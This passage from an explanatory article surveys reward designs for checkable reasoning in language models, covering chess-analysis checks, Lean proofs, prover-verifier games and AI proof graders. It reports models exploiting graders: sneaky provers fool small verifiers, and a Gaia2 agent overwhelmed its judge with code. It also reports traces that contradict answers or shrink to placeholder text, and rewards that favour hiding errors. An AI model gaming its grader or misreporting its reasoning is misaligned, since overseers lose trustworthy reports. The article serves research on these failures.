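$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left((1-\mu_k)/T\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((1-\mu_j)/T\right)}$$

The temperature *T* controls how strongly the weights depend on the averages. With *T* = 1 and averages of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20 for three claim types, the weights are 0.20, 0.38 and 0.42. A minimum weight of 0.05 keeps every type in training.

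The models learned to recognise checks almost at once, and the weight for that claim fell from one seventh to the minimum within 20 training steps. (With seven claim types and the temperature *T* of 1 that the paper lists, the formula can't produce a weight below 0.058, so this run probably used a lower temperature.) Adaptive weights helped most when the model had started with a million example positions instead of 10,000. In that case, the average win-rate error was 18.7 points with adaptive weights and 22.0 with fixed weights.

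### Better analysis, same moves

The table compares two 8-billion-parameter models after they learned the format, after further training with the move reward alone, and after VPS. The win-rate error is in percentage points, and "consistent" is the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistent | Captures described correctly | Different moves analyzed |
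|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, format only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% | 39.9% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3, outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% | 21.5% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3, VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% | 61.5% | 3.1 |
| Llama, format only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% | 46.3% | 2.6 |
| Llama, outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% | 12.0% | 2.4 |
| Llama, VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% | 52.3% | 4.9 |

The outcome reward more than doubled the share of best moves but made the written analysis worse in most respects. The model trained with VPS found the best move about as often, and its analysis improved. VPS added little time to training, 630 seconds per step compared with 610 without it, because Stockfish had analyzed all the positions in advance.

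Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, so the win-rate errors partly reflect missing claims. Bad estimates alone would be unlikely to produce Llama's average error of 73 points under the outcome reward. Its analysis had probably become less complete as well as less accurate.

These measures are also very close to what VPS rewards, so some improvement was expected. In a more independent test, three language models rated traces from 1 to 5, using Stockfish's analysis as a guide. At equal accuracy, Qwen3's traces averaged 3.42 with VPS and 2.58 with the outcome reward, and Llama's averaged 3.27 and 2.27. However, the outcome-trained models in this comparison had not learned the format, and the instructions for rating clarity favored named moves and win rates, which the format always includes. Ratings for relevance, which depend more on whether the moves are worth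 considering, rose by only 0.4 and 0.6 points.

The more accurate analysis hardly changed which moves the models chose, which suggests that they chose largely without relying on the claims they wrote. The consistency score can't rule this out, because a model can choose a move first and then give it the highest win rate. VPS improves the validity of the claims, but these results are not evidence of their causal importance.

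A smaller experiment on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model produced a similar pattern. Here the program checked the trace's arithmetic and whether its conclusion matched the final answer.

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic claims | Answer matches the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Format, then outcome reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

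Kim and colleagues' figures show that outcome training slightly improved the arithmetic, although they write that the training degraded it. The match between trace and answer clearly declined. More than a third of the outcome-trained model's answers contradicted its working, yet it solved almost as many problems as the VPS model.

### Claims that escape the check

The arithmetic check tests whether a calculation is correct, but not whether the problem calls for it. In the face-mask problem from the first section, a program that looks for arithmetic would accept 6 × 2 = 12 and ignore the false claim that there are two days in a day. In chess, a remark that a knight can't safely move is outside the format, so it can be false without a penalty.

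*Debate-to-Skill* (2026), a system for matching users' requests to AI agents, has an even narrower check. It gives a reward of 1 for the right verdict, 0.1 for including all the required sections and 0.1 for citing valid skill identifiers. The reward does not depend on whether the argument in those sections supports the verdict. The system instead encourages sound arguments by having the model imitate complete example traces.

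A model can also make claims that are easy to get right. VPS scores the analysis of whichever moves the model discusses, so a model could pick moves with obvious consequences. Some numerical claims are also low-risk. When the claim and Stockfish's figure both exceed 5 pawns in the same direction, the program caps the difference at 2 pawns, because the exact size of a decisive advantage matters little. A claim of +6 then scores at least 0.34, however large the real advantage is.

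Kim and colleagues guard against some of this. A missing claim gets no credit, and their evaluation counts only the first analysis of each move, so repeating a well-predicted move doesn't improve the results. The VPS models also discussed more of Stockfish's top moves than the outcome-trained models did (44% against 30% for Qwen3). If they were avoiding difficult moves, one would expect them to discuss fewer.

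### What Lean checks

Formal proof removes the need to extract claims, because every line is in a language that a program can check. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own language. Here is a three-line example:

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  use n
  omega
```

The first line states that for every natural number *n* there is a number *k* such that *n* + *n* = 2*k*. The next two lines are tactics, which are instructions that transform the goal, the statement that remains to be proved. `use n` substitutes *n* for *k*, which leaves the goal *n* + *n* = 2*n*. `omega`, a built-in procedure for arithmetic with whole numbers, proves that goal.

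Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof, and its kernel checks that proof against the rules of Lean's logic. Users can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or add their own axioms, so a proof counts as complete only if it contains no `sorry` and relies on no extra axioms.

Lean would reject a proof that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, because no theorem allows that step. An outcome reward for a complete Lean proof therefore also depends on every step being valid.

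### AlphaProof and rewards for whole proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned from rewards of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, compares the setup to a game. The position consists of the facts proved so far and the current goal, the moves are tactics, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. The training method came from AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

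Such a system needs a large supply of formal problems, and writing them by hand is slow. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on a set of 80 million. A bad translation does little harm at this stage, because a statement that differs from what the problem's author meant can still be a useful exercise, and Lean will accept only valid proofs of it.

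For a particularly hard problem, AlphaProof generates variants and trains only on those and the original. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest.

*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) also rewards only complete proofs and counts syntax errors and timeouts as failures. As with other outcome rewards, a nearly finished proof gets the same reward as a nonsensical one.

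### Rewards for single tactics

Lean reports where a proof fails, so it can also supply a reward for each step. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use these reports in place of a process reward model. If the first error occurs at tactic *j*, the score of tactic *k* is

$$\varphi_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{the whole proof is correct} \\ d_1 & \text{the proof fails and } k < j \\ d_2 & \text{the proof fails and } k \geq j \end{cases}$$

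A tactic's advantage is its score minus the share of attempts at the same theorem that succeeded. The training program adds this to the ordinary outcome advantage only for the tactic's first token. For illustration, suppose one of four attempts succeeds, with $d_1 = 0.5$ and $d_2 = 0$.

| Tactic | Outcome advantage | Tactic advantage | Total for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the correct proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
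| In a failed proof, before the error | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.33 |
| In a failed proof, from the error on | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.83 |

With these values, training still discourages the sound tactics in a failed proof, though less than it discourages the failing ones. If all four attempts fail, the outcome advantages are zero but the sound tactics get +0.5, so the model can learn from theorems it never proves.

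However, Lean's acceptance of a single tactic means less than its acceptance of a whole proof. If the model replaces `use n` with `use 2` in the example, Lean accepts the tactic and changes the goal to *n* + *n* = 2 × 2. The step is logically valid because proving this equation would prove the theorem, but the equation is false for most *n*, so nothing the model writes next can prove it. Lean reports an error only at `omega`, so `use 2` gets the same score as a useful step. Kim and Yun describe their rule as an approximation of the progress rewards in the previous section, which score each step by the chance of completing the proof. That chance is zero after `use 2`, so the approximation can be poor.

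The rule can also penalize correct work. If a proof splits into two independent cases and the first case contains an error, every tactic after the first error gets $d_2$, including those in a correct second case. Kim and Yun justify this by pointing out that the model wrote those tactics after an invalid beginning.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on MiniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. The figures are the percentages of theorems the models proved within a given number of attempts.

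| Model | Attempts | MiniF2F, before | MiniF2F, after | ProofNet, before | ProofNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | 32 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| STP-Lean | 64 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP | 32 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP | 64 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 17.7 | 18.5 |

The gains are small, and the table doesn't show how much the tactic rewards contributed, because the new training also rewarded whole proofs. Kim and Yun report that using both rewards worked better than using the whole-proof reward alone in most settings.

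### A valid proof of a different statement

A complete Lean proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but not that it expresses what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can validly prove that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1.

A less obvious mismatch occurred in research mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that some intermediate results differ.

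One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function $N^{-1}F$ and its first *m* derivatives by the size of another function *F* and its derivatives:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

The paper's lemma needs *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker, so Lean has not checked the lemma as the paper states it. A bound on a term involving pressure also has a different formula in Lean and a substantially different proof.

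Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but argue that it does not show that the written proof is correct. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

A simpler test shows how a mismatch can arise. Bastounis and colleagues took the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and wrote a false proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof. It returned a correct proof that used the right factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who checked only that Lean accepted the proof could wrongly conclude that the original argument was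 sound.

The same problem affects training. If a model writes an informal trace and then a Lean proof, and only the proof earns a reward, it can abandon a bad argument and prove the theorem another way. This helps it find proofs, but the reward does not test the informal trace. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not solve this, because someone would still have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. That result concerns the worst case and does not measure how often translations fail in practice.

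A valid proof also does not have to explain its result. Even in the three-line example, `omega` proves the equation without showing why it holds. A complete proof is valid in the strictest sense, but it may not be sufficient for a person who wants to follow the argument. A reward of 0 or 1 also does not favor short proofs over long ones.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, with Lean proofs for all of them. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), OpenAI's repository reported no use of `sorry`. A much larger release two months later had far less complete checking.

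On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

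Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after their release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that it also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. A human reader can easily miss a sign error, but Lean would have rejected a proof of the same argument.

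Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he told Scientific American that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the majority, which Lean has not checked. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

Reading the rest is slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, so for most results readers can't see how the model arrived at its argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 of the manuscripts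 in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one that Lean had verified.

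## Proofs graded by other models

More than half of OpenAI's main results have no Lean proof, and neither does most other mathematical writing. Developers can reward an argument in ordinary language by having another language model score it. This grader needs no translation into Lean and can assess any claim, even one that does not fit a fixed format. But it is learned, like the step scorers that policies exploited in earlier experiments, so its designers have to make it hard to fool. Some train it on deliberate deceptions, and others use a second model to check its criticisms.

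### A prover and a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large OpenAI model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. Both belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The models are now outdated, but later papers still use the framework.

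The game has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover designed to fool it. The researchers pursued both by training the two models in rounds on grade-school math problems with known answers.

1. The training program collects solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. A new verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.
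2. A fresh copy of the original prover trains against this verifier. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. The helpful role calls for right and convincing solutions, the sneaky role for wrong but convincing ones.
3. The new prover's solutions join the training data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. An answer fits the role if it is right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. The reward that worked best was

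$$R = \begin{cases} V' & V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

The table applies this formula to four solutions.

| Solution | *V′* | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
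| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In Kirchner and colleagues' setup, a correct but unconvincing solution in the helpful role gets a lower reward than a wrong but fairly convincing one. They put persuasiveness first because training went better that way. When they put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, and they suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the errors.

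Sneaky solutions became subtler from round to round. In an early round, the prover rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later round, it had to calculate how much two flatmates would each pay for paint. It correctly divided 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon, but gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concluded that they needed four gallons instead of three, and that each owed $100 instead of $75. The small verifier gave this solution a high score, even though a calculator would catch the error.

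The researchers also trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack of up to 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. In the simplest attack, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, and the attack succeeded once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right.

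A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of the usual size.

The labels in this game depend only on the final answer. If a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, the verifier learns to treat it as a good solution.

### What people could detect

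In the main human trial in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 people made 15,983 judgements of whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. Some solutions came from a prover trained only with an outcome reward. During training, it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the heavily trained prover as on those from less trained versions of it.

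When the helpful prover was trained with the game, people judged its solutions more accurately and faster in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy for people to check as the untrained prover's, and it solved more problems.

However, the wrong solutions in this trial were the helpful prover's accidental mistakes. The only human results for sneaky solutions come from a pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution. They missed more errors in later rounds, but fatigue may have contributed, because they saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. GPT-4's ratings suggest that the errors became harder to find. On average, the parts of a sneaky solution became more valid over the rounds, although at least one part still contained a clear flaw.

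### The cost of legibility

The game raised accuracy only half as much as the outcome reward did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60% for the game and 80% for the outcome reward. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that this gap might shrink if one model solved the problem and another then explained the solution, because their prover had to do both in the same text.

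Kim and Lee tested this with small, older models. They first trained a solver with an outcome reward, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time.

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

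The translation reduced accuracy very little. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may also explain part of its deficit. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Another drawback of using a translator is that the text people read cannot affect the answer, because the solver reaches its answer before the translator starts writing.

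### Scores for several qualities at once

The game needs reference answers to label solutions as right or wrong. Wang and colleagues, whose confidence score did worse than picking traces at random, avoid this need by adding scores for relevance and coherence. An 8-billion-parameter model rates relevance, judging whether the trace fits the question and any supporting documents and whether the answer follows from it. A 70-billion-parameter reward model rates coherence, which covers logical consistency, fluency and general quality. After putting the scores on a common scale, the program combines them:

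$$S = 0.1\,S_{\text{confidence}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{relevance}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{coherence}}$$

The table shows how often the answer was right when the program chose among a model's traces at random, by coherence alone, or by the combined score.

| Model | Random | Coherence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.17% | 78.55% | 78.57% |
| Llama-8B trained on R1's traces | 63.46% | 76.35% | 76.16% |
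| Qwen3-8B | 84.87% | 85.54% | 85.65% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from coherence, which is measured by a reward model almost nine times as large as the models it scores. Wang's team then had each model write 20 traces per question and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring trace to the lowest. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.8 points on MATH-500 and 7.1 on a test of predicting what a program does. Because the pairs were fixed before training, the model could not try out new ways to raise its scores. Reinforcement learning on these scores would allow that, and because the largest component includes fluency, a well-written error might score higher than a clumsy but valid argument.

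### How DeepSeekMath-V2 grades proofs

A proof usually has no final answer to compare with a reference, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on experts' marks in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, most of which required proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians marked a sample of these on a three-point scale.

| Score | Proof |
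|---|---|
| 1 | complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details |
| 0 | fatal errors or serious gaps |

Under the rubric, a proof that cites a result from a paper can score 1 only if it also proves that result.

The grader writes an analysis of the proof's faults and then gives a score. If the expert's score is *s* and the grader's is *s′*, the grader's reward is

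$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward does not depend on the grader's analysis, so a grader that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0.5 gets the full reward even if it invented the fault. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used experts' marks to train a second grader, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark, so that a correct score given for an invented reason could earn nothing.

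The average quality of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The second grader measured that quality after its marks had served as the reward, so some of the rise may come from the first grader learning what the second marks highly. Since accuracy did not change, there is no sign that the first grader missed fewer errors. This is unsurprising, because the second grader checks the faults that an analysis reports and has nothing to check when the first grader overlooks one.

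### A reward for admitting faults

Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs, using the grader's score as the reward. They noticed that when the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found faults. The model therefore also earns a reward for assessing its own work. If the response is in the right format, the total is

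$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where *s* is now the grader's score for the proof, *s′* the model's own score and *m* the quality of its self-assessment. The table assumes *m* = 1.

| Grader's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model scores 0.24 higher for admitting a failure than for hiding it, so it can learn even from problems it never solves. A correct proof still scores much higher, which encourages the model to repair the faults it finds.

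But the reward measures agreement with the grader. If the grader misses a fatal error in a proof, the model earns 1 for calling the proof correct and only 0.76 for honestly giving itself 0, so the reward favors hiding the error.

The scale can also reward leaving out the hard part of a proof. Suppose a model can prove a difficult step only 30% of the time, and a failed attempt contains an obvious error and scores 0, so attempting the step scores 0.3 on average. If the model instead writes that the step is easy to see, and the grader treats this as an omitted detail, the proof scores 0.5. The rubric gives 0 for a severe omission, so the score depends on whether the grader recognizes how much is missing.

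### How harder proofs get their labels

As the prover improved, experts found its errors harder to spot and took longer to mark its proofs, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. For each new proof, the grader writes many independent analyses. If an analysis reports a fault, the second grader checks it several times, and the majority result decides whether the fault is real. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets a score of 1. The program discards unclear cases or passes them to experts.

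This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues state that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

Running many analyses helps catch faults that the grader notices only some of the time. If each of 64 independent analyses has a 10% chance of finding a fault, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.1%. But if the grader cannot recognize a certain kind of error, every analysis will miss it. The faulty proof then gets a 1, and the next grader is trained on that label.

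### Competition results

For difficult problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts by writing 64 proofs and grading each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs to address the criticisms, stopping after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 gradings. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for 83.3% of the points, and earned 73.8% at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both are gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90.

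Mathematical experts working with DeepSeek, not the competitions' official graders, marked these proofs. Shao and colleagues also report that the model wrote better first attempts than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own. DeepSeek's grader judged that comparison, which favored the model because it had been trained to get high scores from that grader.

Official graders have since scored a successor from NVIDIA. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward for proofs but dropped the self-assessment term. They trained on 9,597 problems that their model had solved in one to three of four attempts. Their competition system combined this model with two others, one of which had learned from example proofs that included self-assessments, so the result does not show whether the dropped term was useful.

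The system wrote 384 proofs for each problem, and two of the models each graded every proof eight times. It accepted a proof only if all 16 gradings gave full marks. Otherwise, it revised the best attempts for up to seven more rounds. At the 2026 IMO it scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

The system's own graders estimated the total at about 32, as did a separate jury of models that assessed the proofs afterwards. Both estimates were close to the official result but too high, because the models gave too much credit for the two problems the system did not solve. They correctly recognized the four complete proofs. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot, because the separate jury made the same mistake as the system's own graders.

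Smaller projects use models to grade proofs in final evaluations as well as in training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ran DeepSeek's search with a 30-billion-parameter model and had a DeepSeek model grade the proofs on one benchmark so that others could repeat the test. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small model on rubric scores from a 20-billion-parameter judge, chosen partly for its speed. The small model's scores rose in training and on two proof benchmarks.

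### What convinces a grader

All these rewards depend on what the grader accepts, which may not be true. *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports that a model learned to exploit its judge during training. The model began to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept actions it should have rejected.

AI judges can give high marks to false proofs in mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026) asked models to prove a false statement in algebra, and some did so by falsely claiming that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain. Nearly every leading AI judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. In another problem, half of the statement was false, and a model correctly gave a counterexample. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave this correct answer the same 0.9, deducting 0.1 because the question probably expected a proof.

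Models also often accept false premises when they write proofs. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the best model in a 2025 test "proved" false theorems about 29% of the time. A grader with the same tendency would probably accept such proofs.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judges' errors, reports that one language model wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses on MATH-500 and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges also accept responses with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. The table shows how often four older models accepted these as correct.

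| Judge | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

These rates show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses can be a poor predictor of its accuracy once a policy starts exploiting its weaknesses. The rates do not apply directly to proofs, because problems like those in MATH-500 have short answers, and an empty response may be less likely to pass a grader that has to list a proof's faults. The review also describes a policy, trained against a process reward model, that lost 43% of its gain in reward when only the wording of its responses was changed.

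Stricter judges instead reject too many correct responses. One reward model in the review accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Training with it would discourage many sound arguments.

### Larger panels and better labels

Another way to make a grader stricter is to run it several times and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. If the grader had the error rates reported for MATH-500 and its runs were independent, using eight runs would mean accepting about 0.02% of faulty proofs but only 24% of correct ones.

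*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses this rule with a grader whose training also involved a second grader. The second grader compares each analysis with an expert's, so it can penalize missed faults, which a check of only the reported faults cannot do. The resulting system scored 82.1, substantially higher than GPT-5.5, on a measure that combines how many proofs a system wrongly accepts and how many it wrongly rejects.

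In practice, the runs are not independent. The NVIDIA graders and the separate jury overrated the same two proofs, and adding more graders of the same kind would probably not have corrected this. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns more generally that correlated errors become a greater risk as feedback relies less on independent evidence.

Training a grader on deliberate errors can help it notice mistakes it used to miss. In the prover-verifier game, this training made successful attacks take longer, at least for the kinds of attack the researchers tried. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) applied the idea to harder mathematics. It tested 20 leading models on American olympiad proofs with planted errors, and none matched the experts' level of agreement. Training on automatically generated faulty proofs brought graders' marks closer to those of experts.

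Other projects look for more reliable labels. *ProofVerifier* (2026) combines the verdicts of several models with human audits, reducing the work of labelling more than 12-fold. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels a proof correct only if a Lean version compiles and another model confirms that the written steps match it. Lean guarantees that the formal proof is correct, but the written proof's label still depends on a model's judgement that the two are the same argument.

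## Rewards for reasoning that the model uses and a reader can check

A grader sees only the finished text, so it can't tell whether the model needed the argument to reach its answer. The model may have chosen the answer first and then written a flawless justification. Yu and colleagues at Stanford built separate measures of causal importance and sufficiency. They used them to study how outcome rewards affect reasoning traces, and then added both measures to the reward.

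### Cutting the trace short

Their measure of causal importance, CIR, tests how much the model's answer changes when it loses part of its trace. After the model has written a trace of *T* tokens and an answer, a program keeps only the first *k* tokens and makes the model answer at once. It records $p_k$, the probability that the model now gives to its original answer, and compares it with $p_T$, the probability after the whole trace. CIR is the average difference over all the cuts:

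$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = h\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p) + h(q)}{2}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose three models work out the price of the $80 coat from the section on step rewards, and all answer $66 after three steps. For simplicity, the table includes only traces cut at the end of a step.

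| Model | $p$ after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the price gradually | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Knows the price from the start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | below 0.01 |
| Stays unsure until the last step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The second model's steps may all be correct, but it would have given the same answer without them. CIR uses the model's own answer, so a trace can score highly even if that answer is wrong.

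### Reading the trace without the question

The measure of sufficiency, SR, uses a second model as the reader. The program first deletes the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. The reader, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, then follows the remaining trace $t'$ twice, once with the question *q* and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbb{1}\left[y_{\text{with}} = y_{\text{without}}\right]$$

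where $y_{\text{with}}$ and $y_{\text{without}}$ are the reader's two answers. SR is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. If the trace contains everything the reader needs, the question should make no difference. Here are four possible traces for the coat.

| Trace | Answer with the question | Without it | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80 − 20 = 60. 10% of 60 is 6. 60 + 6 = 66." | 66 | 66 | 1 |
| "Subtract the discount, then add the tax." | 66 | none | 0 |
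| "The coat costs sixty-six dollars." | 66 | 66 | 1 |
| "An $80 coat is 25% off, with 10% tax added afterwards." | 66 | 66 | 1 |

The first trace loses its "66", but the reader can still add 60 and 6. The third contains no reasoning but passes because the program looks only for the exact answer. The fourth passes because it repeats the question and the reader then solves the problem.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is permissive, and trust low scores more than high ones. Because the formula compares the reader only with itself, a trace so empty that the reader gives up both times would score 1, although the low scores they report for vague traces suggest this was uncommon. Replacing the reader with gpt-4.1-mini hardly changed the results (correlation 0.97).

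### Forty tasks under an outcome reward

The main experiment used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. The researchers mostly chose tasks the model could already sometimes solve. They trained it on each task with an outcome reward and 20,000 examples.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to write. Scores that started low rarely recovered. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, and SR usually fell where accuracy rose by less.

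Some traces became almost empty. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, a small Llama model wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace, copying the placeholder text from its instructions. On a task about rearranging matrices, Qwen's accuracy improved while its traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate results.

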